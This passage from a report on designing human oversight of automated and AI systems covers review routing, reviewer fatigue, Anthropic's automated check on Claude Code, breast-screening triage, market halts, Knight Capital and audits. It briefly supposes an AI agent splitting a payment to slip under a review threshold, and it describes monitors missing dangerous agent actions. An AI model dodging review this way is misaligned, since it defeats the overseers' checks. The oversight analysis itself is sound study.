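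That experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best design would still send some statements to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving them all to the AI. The fact-checkers had no special training, so experts might improve accuracy more. But whenever a machine improves and its reviewers don't, m − h shrinks and fewer cases are worth sending.

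### Workload limits and tired reviewers

If one reviewer is better than everyone else at everything, the basic rule sends that person every case. Alves and colleagues avoid this with a system called DeCCaF. One model estimates the machine's chance of being right on each case, and another estimates each reviewer's chance. A separate program then assigns the whole batch so that no reviewer exceeds their daily limit. A slightly weaker reviewer may get a case because the best one is more useful on other cases.

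Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on applications to open bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent, with teams of nine simulated analysts. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. It needs only one analyst's past decision on each case, which is realistic because few companies pay a whole team to judge the same application.

DeCCaF assumes that an analyst's hundredth review of the day is as good as the first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In one example, a reviewer's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as they warm up, then falls towards 70%. The paper's system, FALCON, tracks how many cases the person has already judged, so it may send a hard case to a fresh reviewer but withhold an equally hard one from a tired reviewer.

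Reviewing a case tires a person and makes them slightly worse at later ones. FALCON learns to account for this fatigue when deciding which cases to send to a person. During training, it increases the penalty for sending a case whenever it exceeds the limit on human reviews. It was generally more accurate than rival methods on four sets of images. But the reviewers were simulated, and their fatigue followed the pattern the system was designed for. They also never recovered during a session, while real reviewers can take breaks.

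### Can more review make a system less safe?

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies the idea to coding agents. Software gives each action a risk score, and every action above a threshold goes to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first C reviews and then declines. After n reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

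With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect up to the 25th review, catches 80% of dangerous actions by the 35th and only 20% from the 65th onwards. A low threshold tires the reviewer, while a high one lets dangerous actions through unseen. Turan looked for the threshold that let the fewest through in total:

| C | Share reviewed at the best threshold | Dangerous actions that pass at the best threshold | Dangerous actions that pass when everything is reviewed |
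|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With C = 25, the share of dangerous actions that get through is 42% when 36% of all actions skip review, compared with 57% when the person reviews everything.

This is a simulation on 125 actions, with no measurements of real reviewers. The result follows from its assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. Turan also chose mostly difficult actions and labelled two-thirds of them as dangerous or in need of approval. In ordinary work, where nearly all actions are safe, the best share to review would probably be much lower. The simulated reviewer also catches far too many dangerous actions when fresh, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers blocked even early in a session.

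Still, the simulation shows that asking a person to approve a harmless action uses up attention that a later, dangerous one may need. An approval policy can easily overlook this. The table also suggests that review capacity matters more than the choice of threshold. Even with the best threshold at C = 25, 42% of dangerous actions get through, while doubling the capacity cuts that to 22%. In the model, five people reviewing 25 actions each would catch every dangerous action.

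### When several agents share one person

An agent that is missing information often doesn't have to wait for a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models several agents that share one supervisor. In each period, an agent can either search existing records for the information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also ask the supervisor and continue while the question is pending. The supervisor is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. An agent withdraws its question if it finds the answer first.

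Each failed search makes the next one less promising, because the information may not be in the records at all. If p is the chance that it is there and s is the chance that one search finds it when it is, the chance of success after k failures is

p × s × (1 − s)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − s)^k)

With p = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the first search succeeds 30% of the time. That chance falls to 21% after one failure and 8% after three. At some point, asking becomes a better choice than searching again. An agent with plenty of other work may benefit from asking early, because it can keep working while it waits for the supervisor's answer.

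The paper also proves that no ranking of questions is optimal if each task is assessed separately. Suppose a supervisor answers one question an hour. A report is finished except for one answer, and each hour of delay costs €1. A purchase also needs an answer but has two hours of other work left, and each hour of delay after that costs €10. The supervisor should answer the report's question first, because the purchase can wait an hour for its answer without finishing any later.

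If there is a second, identical purchase and the supervisor still starts with the report, one purchase finishes an hour late, which costs €10. Answering both purchases' questions first delays the report by two hours, which costs €2. The supervisor should therefore answer the report's question last instead of first, even though nothing about the report has changed.

Finding the exact best order becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so the paper proposes a shortcut that estimates how much the two tasks in each pair would delay each other. On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, the shortcut's average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for deciding when to ask a person. The shortcut also had the lowest average cost in a trial with AI agents doing procurement tasks.

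These savings come from less waiting, searching and interruption. The model assumes that the supervisor's answers are always right, so it can't show whether better coordination would improve them. It also assumes that the system has an accurate estimate of each search's chance of success. An agent that overestimates this chance will search for too long before asking.

### An automated check on coding agents

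Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code, which operates on a large scale, blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

In the study with 1,053 testers, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people blocked 13.6%. The check's performance did not decline over long sessions. People let through about eight times as many dangerous commands as the check did. If the share of dangerous commands stayed the same, an agent using the check could therefore take about eight times as many actions as one supervised by people before the same number got through.

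Adding the testers' approval to the check would have helped very little. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only six of those (about 5%), compared with 15% of the commands it caught. The difference is too large to be chance alone, and suggests that the dangerous commands the check misses often look harmless to people too.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and the two groups may have been doing different work.

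Returning to manual approval helps when the check repeatedly flags danger, but a dangerous action that the check classifies as safe isn't blocked and never reaches the user. Anthropic sensibly still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### AI triage in breast screening

The strongest evidence for routing comes from a Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to a system in which an AI first scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also marked suspicious areas.

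With AI support, radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that they also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without AI.

Finding more cancers isn't enough to show that screening has improved, because some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report these results:

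| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% drop in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of 20% or more, and narrowly did. The improvement in the share of cancers found was statistically significant.

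MASAI shows that this kind of triage can cut the reading work by almost half without making screening noticeably worse, and it probably makes screening better. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from routing. Removing the second radiologist from most scans is unlikely to reveal more cancers by itself, so the AI's marks probably helped, or radiologists may have looked harder at high-risk scans.

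In the trial, a radiologist still read every scan, a safeguard that many routing proposals lack. A low score could therefore remove the second reader but could not clear a woman by itself.

### Comparing independent judgements

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests another way to use disagreement between people and machines. In its hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge a case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen either answer, breaks the tie. This prevents people from rubber-stamping the AI's answer, because they don't see it before judging.

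Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which the person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They recombined more than 41,000 recorded judgements from ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

The gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who saw the AI's correct advice switched to it only 34% of the time, whereas independent tiebreakers chose the correct answer 71% of the time. But the tree did worse when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. Tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer in 47% of those cases, while people who had seen the advice kept their own correct answer in 80%.

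Overall, the tree was about 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. The advantage would disappear if errors on the cases the AI got wrong were about three times as harmful as other errors. This could matter in medicine or security, where the cases the AI gets wrong may also be the most harmful to miss.

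The tree also saves little human time, because a person still judges every case and 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, needed a second person. It is better suited to work such as diagnosis, where avoiding a wrong answer matters much more than saving a second person's time, than to reviewing hundreds of agent actions an hour. Berger and colleagues suggest using the most skilled people as tiebreakers, since only a minority of cases reach them. Weak tiebreakers made the tree less accurate than ordinary AI advice.

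### When the machine is confidently wrong

Routing fails when the machine is wrong but reports high confidence. Suppose the bank's software estimated a 1% chance of error on payment B when the true figure was 10%. A review would then appear to lose €50, so B would stay with the machine and the bank would miss the most valuable review of the five. The mistake could also last a long time, because analysts check only the payments they receive and would produce no evidence about payments like B.

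Breast screening offers some evidence of how common such cases are. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a program on Norwegian scans. The newer version was better at recognising cancers that radiologists had caught at screening, giving its highest score to 93.5% of them, up from 87.1%. It was no better at recognising interval cancers, the ones radiologists had missed, and the share given the highest score stayed at about 45%.

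In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, a study of women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers, the AI gave a high risk score to only one of 18 cancers that screening had missed and a low score to eight. Some of the cancers that screening misses aren't visible on the earlier scan, so a low score isn't always an avoidable mistake.

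Agents also fail without raising an alarm. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs, and an agent or tool flagged a problem in only 31% of them. A system that sent runs to a person only after such a flag would have missed the other 69%.

The hybrid confirmation tree can't catch a mistake that the first person and the AI share. Out of every 100 cases in Berger and colleagues' data, the AI got about 23 wrong. The first person disagreed with it in about 13 of those and made the same mistake in roughly 10, which the tree accepted without further review. People were wrong in over 40% of the cases that the AI got wrong, compared with under 30% of those it got right.

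Any routing system therefore needs random checks on the cases it would normally leave alone, including those on which the machine is most confident. In MASAI, some scans with scores below 10 would get a second reading. In a hybrid confirmation tree, another person would review some of the cases on which the first person and the AI agreed.

The checkers shouldn't see the machine's answer or its confidence, and they shouldn't automatically overrule the machine. On payment E, the analyst is wrong twice as often as the software, so if they disagree, the payment should go to another expert or wait for evidence of what happened. Rare or costly cases need extra checks, because a simple random sample may contain hardly any of them. The organisation must then correct for the extra checks when it estimates the overall error rate.

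Careful checkers can't find an error that leaves no visible trace. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 46 women with interval cancers and judged 41% to be truly negative. Only later diagnoses can reveal such cases, which is why MASAI followed its participants for two years. Similarly, a bank can learn of fraud its software missed when customers report payments that the software approved.

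Using a slot for a random check instead of a case with a known benefit costs the bank in the example about €150. But random checks can show the bank that its estimate for payments like B is wrong, and it can then start sending those payments to an analyst.

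## Can human judgement be moved to a moment when there is time for it?

Even a well-chosen case can reach a reviewer at a bad moment, when the machine is waiting and other cases are piling up. An organisation can instead change when people judge. They can set rules beforehand that the machine follows at its own speed, slow or hold the machine until someone has looked, or let it act and check its work afterwards.

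Financial markets have tried all three, because trading long ago became too fast for people to approve each order. By 2012, trading programs could send thousands of order messages a second, according to the Chicago Fed's *How Do Broker-Dealers/Futures Commission Merchants Control the Risks of High Speed*.

### Deciding beforehand

People can decide in advance which actions a machine may take, how large or frequent they may be, when it must stop, and what plan it should follow. An hour of careful thought can then apply to millions of actions. People may also pay more attention at this stage. Claude Code's users reject far more plans than single prompts, which suggests that they do.

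The weakness of deciding in advance is that nobody can foresee every case. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

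Models have improved a great deal since then, but the rules people write for them still miss some cases. A ban on selling below cost would have stopped the sale of the cubes, but hardly anyone would have thought to ban live fish. A $200 limit on the week's total losses would have contained the damage from both, because a limit on the outcome applies whatever the cause.

However, the limit has to apply to the right outcome. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The official inquiry, published by the US futures regulator (CFTC) as *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, drew attention to one large investor's automated sale of 75,000 E-mini futures, contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. The investor had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

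In a calm market, that rule stops a big seller from swamping the buyers. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. But that afternoon, fast traders were passing contracts back and forth among themselves, so volume rose without many new buyers. At 50,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 4,500. It finished selling in about 20 minutes. Researchers still dispute how much this sale contributed to the crash, but the rule used volume as a measure of how many people wanted to buy, and it had no price limit.

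Laws are also rules set in advance. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act, first proposed in 2021, was written on the assumption that a system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks once it is in use. Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are defined largely by their intended use. This approach suits a program that marks exams better than an agent that can take on new kinds of work every day.

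### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In August 2012, a software fault cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in under an hour. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

- **From 27 July:** Knight installed new code on the eight servers of its order router, a system that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. A technician missed one server, which kept an old, defective function. Nobody double-checked.
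- **1 August, from about 8:01 a.m.:** An internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
- **9:30 a.m.:** The market opened. The eighth server kept sending orders because it couldn't tell that it had already bought or sold what customers wanted. Senior staff saw large positions building up.
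- **The next 45 minutes:** Engineers searched for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there as well.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had traded 397 million shares while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

People noticed the problem almost immediately, but stopping it took 45 minutes. Their monitoring screen could not block orders, raised no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits staff were supposed to enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The staff had no written procedure for such an emergency. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so a standing instruction to disconnect the router after two minutes of unexplained trading, before looking for the fault, might have kept the total to around $20 million.

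An automatic limit could have been much faster. The account where the unexplained trades collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the router. Knight's unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion, at an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have stopped the router within about a second.

US rules already required something similar. The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that stop an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has an abnormal price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. People choose the limits when they have time to think, and computers apply them to every order. The broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year.

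Knight had reviewed its controls, but mostly by listing those it had and confirming that they worked. It didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. One control restricted how far an order's price could be from the market price, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data in live trading. It fixed that system without looking for similar weaknesses elsewhere. Knight would have been more likely to find the problem if it had begun its review by asking how much each system could lose in a minute and what would stop it.

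### Slowing or holding the machine

Staged release gives new software a small share of the work first, so that a fault does limited damage before someone finds it. Knight installed its code in stages, on a few servers each day. But the trading programme it was written for didn't start until 1 August, so the earlier stages gave no warning of how the servers would handle the programme's orders. To be useful, a stage needs real cases and a comparison of inputs with outputs. It also needs enough cases, because a fault that affects one order in 10,000 probably won't appear in the first 100.

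Designers can also make an action reversible. If an agent's deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, the agent can work at full speed and people have a month to notice a mistake. For an irreversible step, such as sending money abroad, designers can instead add a delay beforehand. Like a review, a delay is worthwhile if it prevents more loss on average than it causes.

Suppose one transfer in 1,000 to a new recipient is fraudulent, half of the victims realise within a day, and the average loss is €4,000. Holding each transfer for a day then saves €2 on average, so the bank should do it if the wait costs customers less than that. The delay achieves nothing if nobody looks at the transfer during that day.

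Some systems are also unsafe to stop halfway. Disconnecting a trading router leaves a broker with unfilled orders, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a database can leave both copies unusable. People therefore have to decide in advance where it is safe to stop.

### Five seconds in the flash crash

Fast systems may need a halt that triggers without a person. The chairman of CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-mini futures trade, testified to the Senate that their price fell 12.75 points in about half a second to reach its lowest point in the flash crash (Duffy, 2010). The last six points took five milliseconds, according to a letter from CME Group, so no person could have reacted in time.

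At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could go through (IFM, 2011). After trading resumed, the price rose by more than 40 points in three minutes.

The timing suggests that the pause helped, though the price might have recovered anyway. The five seconds probably gave buyers, and the programs trading for them, time to place orders before the next sale went through, but were too short for investors to reconsider what American companies are worth. Members of an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short in another crash, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

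Trading in individual shares continued, and some sold at absurd prices. The US already had rules for halting the whole market, but the fall didn't trigger them. IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020) reports a consensus that a halt would have been better. Within two weeks, the SEC was working with exchanges on pauses for individual shares. A later system, limit up/limit down, prevents trades outside a price band and lets normal trading resume if buyers or sellers return within it.

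### Do halts calm markets or draw trading forward?

Market-wide halts, also called circuit breakers, last long enough for people to think. Under current US rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. According to *Critical Market Crashes*, the usual argument for halts is that they give brokers time to contact clients and get new instructions.

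The 7% rule halted US trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts appear to have calmed the market without causing harm. The group consisted of exchanges and a financial industry regulator, with advisers from large investment and trading firms, so it was partly judging its own system. The halts could have worked even though the index closed more than 7% down on three of the four days, because their purpose is to give people time, and the news about the pandemic gave investors good reason to sell.

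Critics argue that a halt can bring about the panic it is meant to prevent. Suppose an investor plans to sell shares this afternoon and sees that the index is down 6.5%. Waiting risks being unable to sell for 15 minutes, so the investor sells now. If enough people do the same, the fall reaches 7% and triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows with a mathematical model that price swings and trading increase sharply as a halt approaches, and reports that market data support these predictions.

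Other evidence from March 2020 suggests the opposite. Research by WFE, the international trade body for exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found larger price swings immediately after trading resumed, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen most.

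But March 2020 is a poor test of the magnet effect. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the market's opening, one after a single second, which left little time for a rush to sell shares. The fourth, on 18 March, came after the index had slid towards the threshold for about two hours.

China fared worse when it halted its whole market on 4 and 7 January 2016. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts failed to stabilise prices and delayed their adjustment to new information. The thresholds were close together, with a 15-minute halt at 5% and an end to the day's trading at 7%, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had a strong reason to sell quickly. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that the pull of price limits on a small group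 of shares grew up to sixfold as a market-wide halt came closer.

Yet *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found the opposite of a magnet effect for daily limits on individual Chinese shares between 2000 and 2011. Trading slowed as prices approached the limit, especially when they were falling. So halts don't always cause a rush, and whether they do probably depends largely on how long people expect to be unable to trade.

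The case for halting trading is strongest when prices fall because of a mistake that a short check can reveal. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated falls caused by erroneous orders and found that halts and price limits were about equally effective against them. The paper warns against extending this result to falls with other causes.

Outside financial markets, people can also change their behaviour to avoid holds. If a company reviews every payment above €10,000, an employee or an AI agent under pressure to finish quickly may split a payment of €15,000 in two. The company can reduce this by counting all payments to the same recipient together, or by reviewing some smaller payments at random.

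### Trading in batches

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, argues that exchanges should take away much of the reward for being fastest by replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders over a short, fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price.

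Suppose someone has offered a share at €10.00 when news arrives that makes it worth €10.10. In continuous trading, the first buyer to react takes the share, even if the next is only a microsecond behind. With batches, the seller has until the end of the interval to withdraw the offer. If the seller doesn't react in time, the quick buyers have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards €10.10.

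A batch of 100 milliseconds gives people no time to think, so batches would help human judgement only indirectly, by reducing the disadvantage to traders of running automatic checks that people have designed. In continuous trading, a trader whose safety check takes five milliseconds can lose every race. With 100-millisecond batches, that delay matters only when news arrives in the last five milliseconds of a batch, or about 5% of the time.

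Exchanges already use single-price auctions to open the day and to restart trading after a halt. The effects of using them all day are less certain. The auctions wouldn't stop a program like Knight's from sending bad orders, and an investor determined to sell could still drive the price down from one auction to the next.

### Checking afterwards

An audit examines a sample of decisions after the machine has made them. If a share p of decisions is wrong and auditors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

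1 − (1 − p)^n

If the error rate is 1%, the chance that 300 decisions are all right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so an auditor who checks 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. For the same chance at another error rate p, auditors need to check roughly 3/p decisions, or about 3,000 if the rate is 0.1%.

The number of decisions an audit needs to check hardly depends on how many the machine makes. An audit of 300 decisions, at six minutes each, takes 30 hours whether the machine makes 100,000 decisions a day or ten million. The audit can therefore keep up with a faster machine without adding staff or shortening each check.

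The formula assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they miss half, they have only a 78% chance of finding one in 300 checks, and they need about 600 checks to reach 95%. A clean audit also doesn't prove there are no errors. After 300 clean checks, the auditors can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, but a system that makes ten million decisions a day with an error rate of 0.5% would still get 50,000 of them wrong.

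Sampling is also a poor way to find one serious fault among a few items. If Knight had inspected four of its eight servers at random, it would have had a 50% chance of missing the faulty one. Checking all eight would have been easy, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the loss.

Suppose software makes 100,000 decisions in a day and gets 1% wrong. The auditors' 300 checks will include about three of the 1,000 errors. If the auditors find the cause, the company can fix it and prevent similar errors tomorrow, but the other 997 have already happened. If the software wrongly refused refunds, the company can search its records for the same fault and pay those customers, whereas it can't undo the disclosure if the software sent medical records to strangers.

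Rollback (returning things to an earlier state) can also be unfair. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled only trades at prices more than 60% away from those just before the worst of the crash, so someone who had sold at half the normal price got no relief. Cancelling trades can also hurt people who relied on them, such as a buyer who has already resold the shares and still has to deliver them.

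A company could hold the day's 100,000 decisions until the auditors have checked their 300, and release them only if the sample looks good. The audit would then protect that day's customers as well as later ones, but it would delay the decisions by a day. That delay may be acceptable for invoices but not for share trades.

### Choosing when to judge

The best time for human judgement depends on whether people can undo the action, whether they can predict the cases, and what a delay would cost:

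| | Action is irreversible | Cases are hard to predict | Delay is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding beforehand | Suitable | Weak, though limits on total loss still help | Suitable |
| Slowing or holding the machine | Suitable | Suitable if someone uses the time to look | Weak |
| Checking afterwards | Weak | Suitable if errors leave a trace | Suitable |

Deleting customer records is irreversible but rarely urgent, so a company can delay each deletion by a week. Mistakes in sorting customers' emails are easy to correct, so the company can let software do the sorting and audit a sample. The hardest decisions, such as those a Patriot missile crew makes, are irreversible, unpredictable and urgent. Automatic intervention at the last moment is much riskier in these cases than for an aircraft about to hit the ground, but people can still limit beforehand where the system may operate and how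 much it may do.

The harm from delay also depends on what rivals do. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while competing exchanges carried on. Regulators at first suspected that this made the disruption worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*, though their final report didn't treat it as a dominant cause. An exchange that pauses alone loses business to its rivals, while any calming effect benefits the whole market. Governments face a similar problem when they consider limiting the speed of warfare.

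Common rules can spread the burden of pausing trading. CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC-SEC Report* (2010) called for the same price limits and similar short pauses across competing markets. Market-wide halts already stop trading on every US stock exchange at once. After March 2020, CME raised its overnight price limit on share-index futures from 5% to 7%, to match the first threshold for a market-wide halt in shares.

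Without common rules, delay puts the careful party at a disadvantage, and a careless party's mistakes may harm outsiders. Knight took a huge loss, but its orders also contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 stocks, so some other investors traded at worse prices. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that AI agents from different organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. A company that makes its purchasing agent wait for approval may lose a deal to a competitor whose agent doesn't wait. The company can't solve that problem alone, but the marketplace where both agents trade could impose the same wait on everyone.

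## Can a better display or procedure make a short check a real one?

Even when an organisation sends people the right cases at the right moment, they will have a minute or less to make some decisions. Designers have proposed many aids, such as explaining the machine's advice, holding it back until the person has answered, or slowing it down. An aid can make people look longer or make each second of looking more informative.

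The evidence-accumulation model shows why this difference matters under a deadline. In the earlier example, a hurried reviewer who received wrong advice was right only 46% of the time. An aid that doubles the evidence the reviewer requires before deciding raises this to 79%, but the decision takes four times as long. An aid that doubles the rate at which useful evidence comes in raises it to 64% without making the decision take longer. Such an aid could be a display that puts the cloud forecast next to the infrared weapon the software has chosen.

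Most of the proposed aids work by getting people to look for longer. They may succeed when nobody is in a hurry, but under a deadline people have to rush the extra step, skip it, or take the time from another case.

### When to show the advice

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop and colleagues gave online participants logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens, with all the necessary rules on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. One group saw the AI's advice together with the puzzle. A second group answered first, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. A third group got a random mix of early advice, late advice and no advice.

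In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half had no clock, while the others saw a countdown and a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. Choosing an inferior medicine counted as half right.

| | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Flawed advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No clock** | | | |
| No AI | 66% | 86 | – |
| Advice first | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
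| Mixed | 73% | 76 | 50% |
| **With a clock** | | | |
| No AI | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice first | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| Mixed | 73% | 54 | 44% |

Without time pressure, the differences between the three groups with AI could be due to chance. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were clearly faster and about as accurate. At those speeds, a person completes about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes when the advice comes first, and 22 when they have to answer first. If all mistakes are equally serious, showing the advice first is the better choice under time pressure.

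Showing the advice first is less attractive when accepting the machine's errors is especially harmful. The AI's advice was flawed in about 40 of every 100 puzzles. Under time pressure, people accepted roughly 24 of those 40 when they saw the advice first and 18 when they answered first. Answering first took an extra 23 minutes per 100 puzzles, or about four minutes for each piece of flawed advice avoided. That would be a short delay for a decision about an air strike but a long one for sorting invoices.

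An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated five-minute blocks with and without a clock. People who had worked against the clock kept about the same pace after it disappeared. A team that learns to check quickly during a busy week may therefore keep doing so after the queue clears.

Swaroop and colleagues also found that some people were consistently more prone than others to accept flawed advice. Among the half who did so most, answering first raised accuracy on hard, timed puzzles from 55% to 70%. The other half took longer and gained little accuracy. Software could therefore ask only the people who benefit to answer first, though this analysis was exploratory and needs a new test.

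Time matters even more in longer tasks. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision. Some could use an AI chatbot from the start, some only in the last third of the time, and some not at all.

People given 10 minutes wrote better essays if they had the chatbot from the start, but people given 30 minutes wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents if they started alone. The extra 20 minutes did little for those who began with AI. Thinking alone first seems to help only when people have enough time to make progress. People's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, so an organisation couldn't find the better order by asking them. Approving a proposal is a different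 job from writing an essay, and the reversal may not occur there.

### Summaries and recommendations

Some designers would have the machine organise the evidence and leave the conclusion to the person. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* with 35 medical professionals (20 in surgery, ten in emergency medicine and five in critical care). The participants listened to 12 reports of about 90 seconds each on badly injured children. They had until 30 seconds after each report ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery.

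Three of the reports came without AI, and three came with a display that collected the important findings as the speaker mentioned them. The other six had the same display, plus a recommendation on each treatment at the end. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7), and 1.26 times as high with the summary alone, though the increase with the summary could be due to chance. The difference between the two displays could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that recommendations are better than summaries. Neither display made people slower.

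It is unclear how much the recommendations themselves contributed. In a third of the decisions, participants had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. When a correct recommendation appeared in time, participants corrected 15 wrong answers but left 51 unchanged. Those 15 corrections amount to about 4% of the decisions, whereas accuracy was roughly ten percentage points higher than without AI. Some participants waited for the recommendation before answering, which may explain part of the remaining gain.

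The late arrival reflects a real problem in emergencies. Software that reads a scan can finish before the doctor opens it, but in a resuscitation room the AI gets its information about the patient at the same time as the team. An early recommendation is based on little information, and by the time the AI has more, the team has already decided. A running summary avoids this problem because it is useful from the start. Participants said they used it to spot abnormal findings and check their reasoning.

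### Making people answer first

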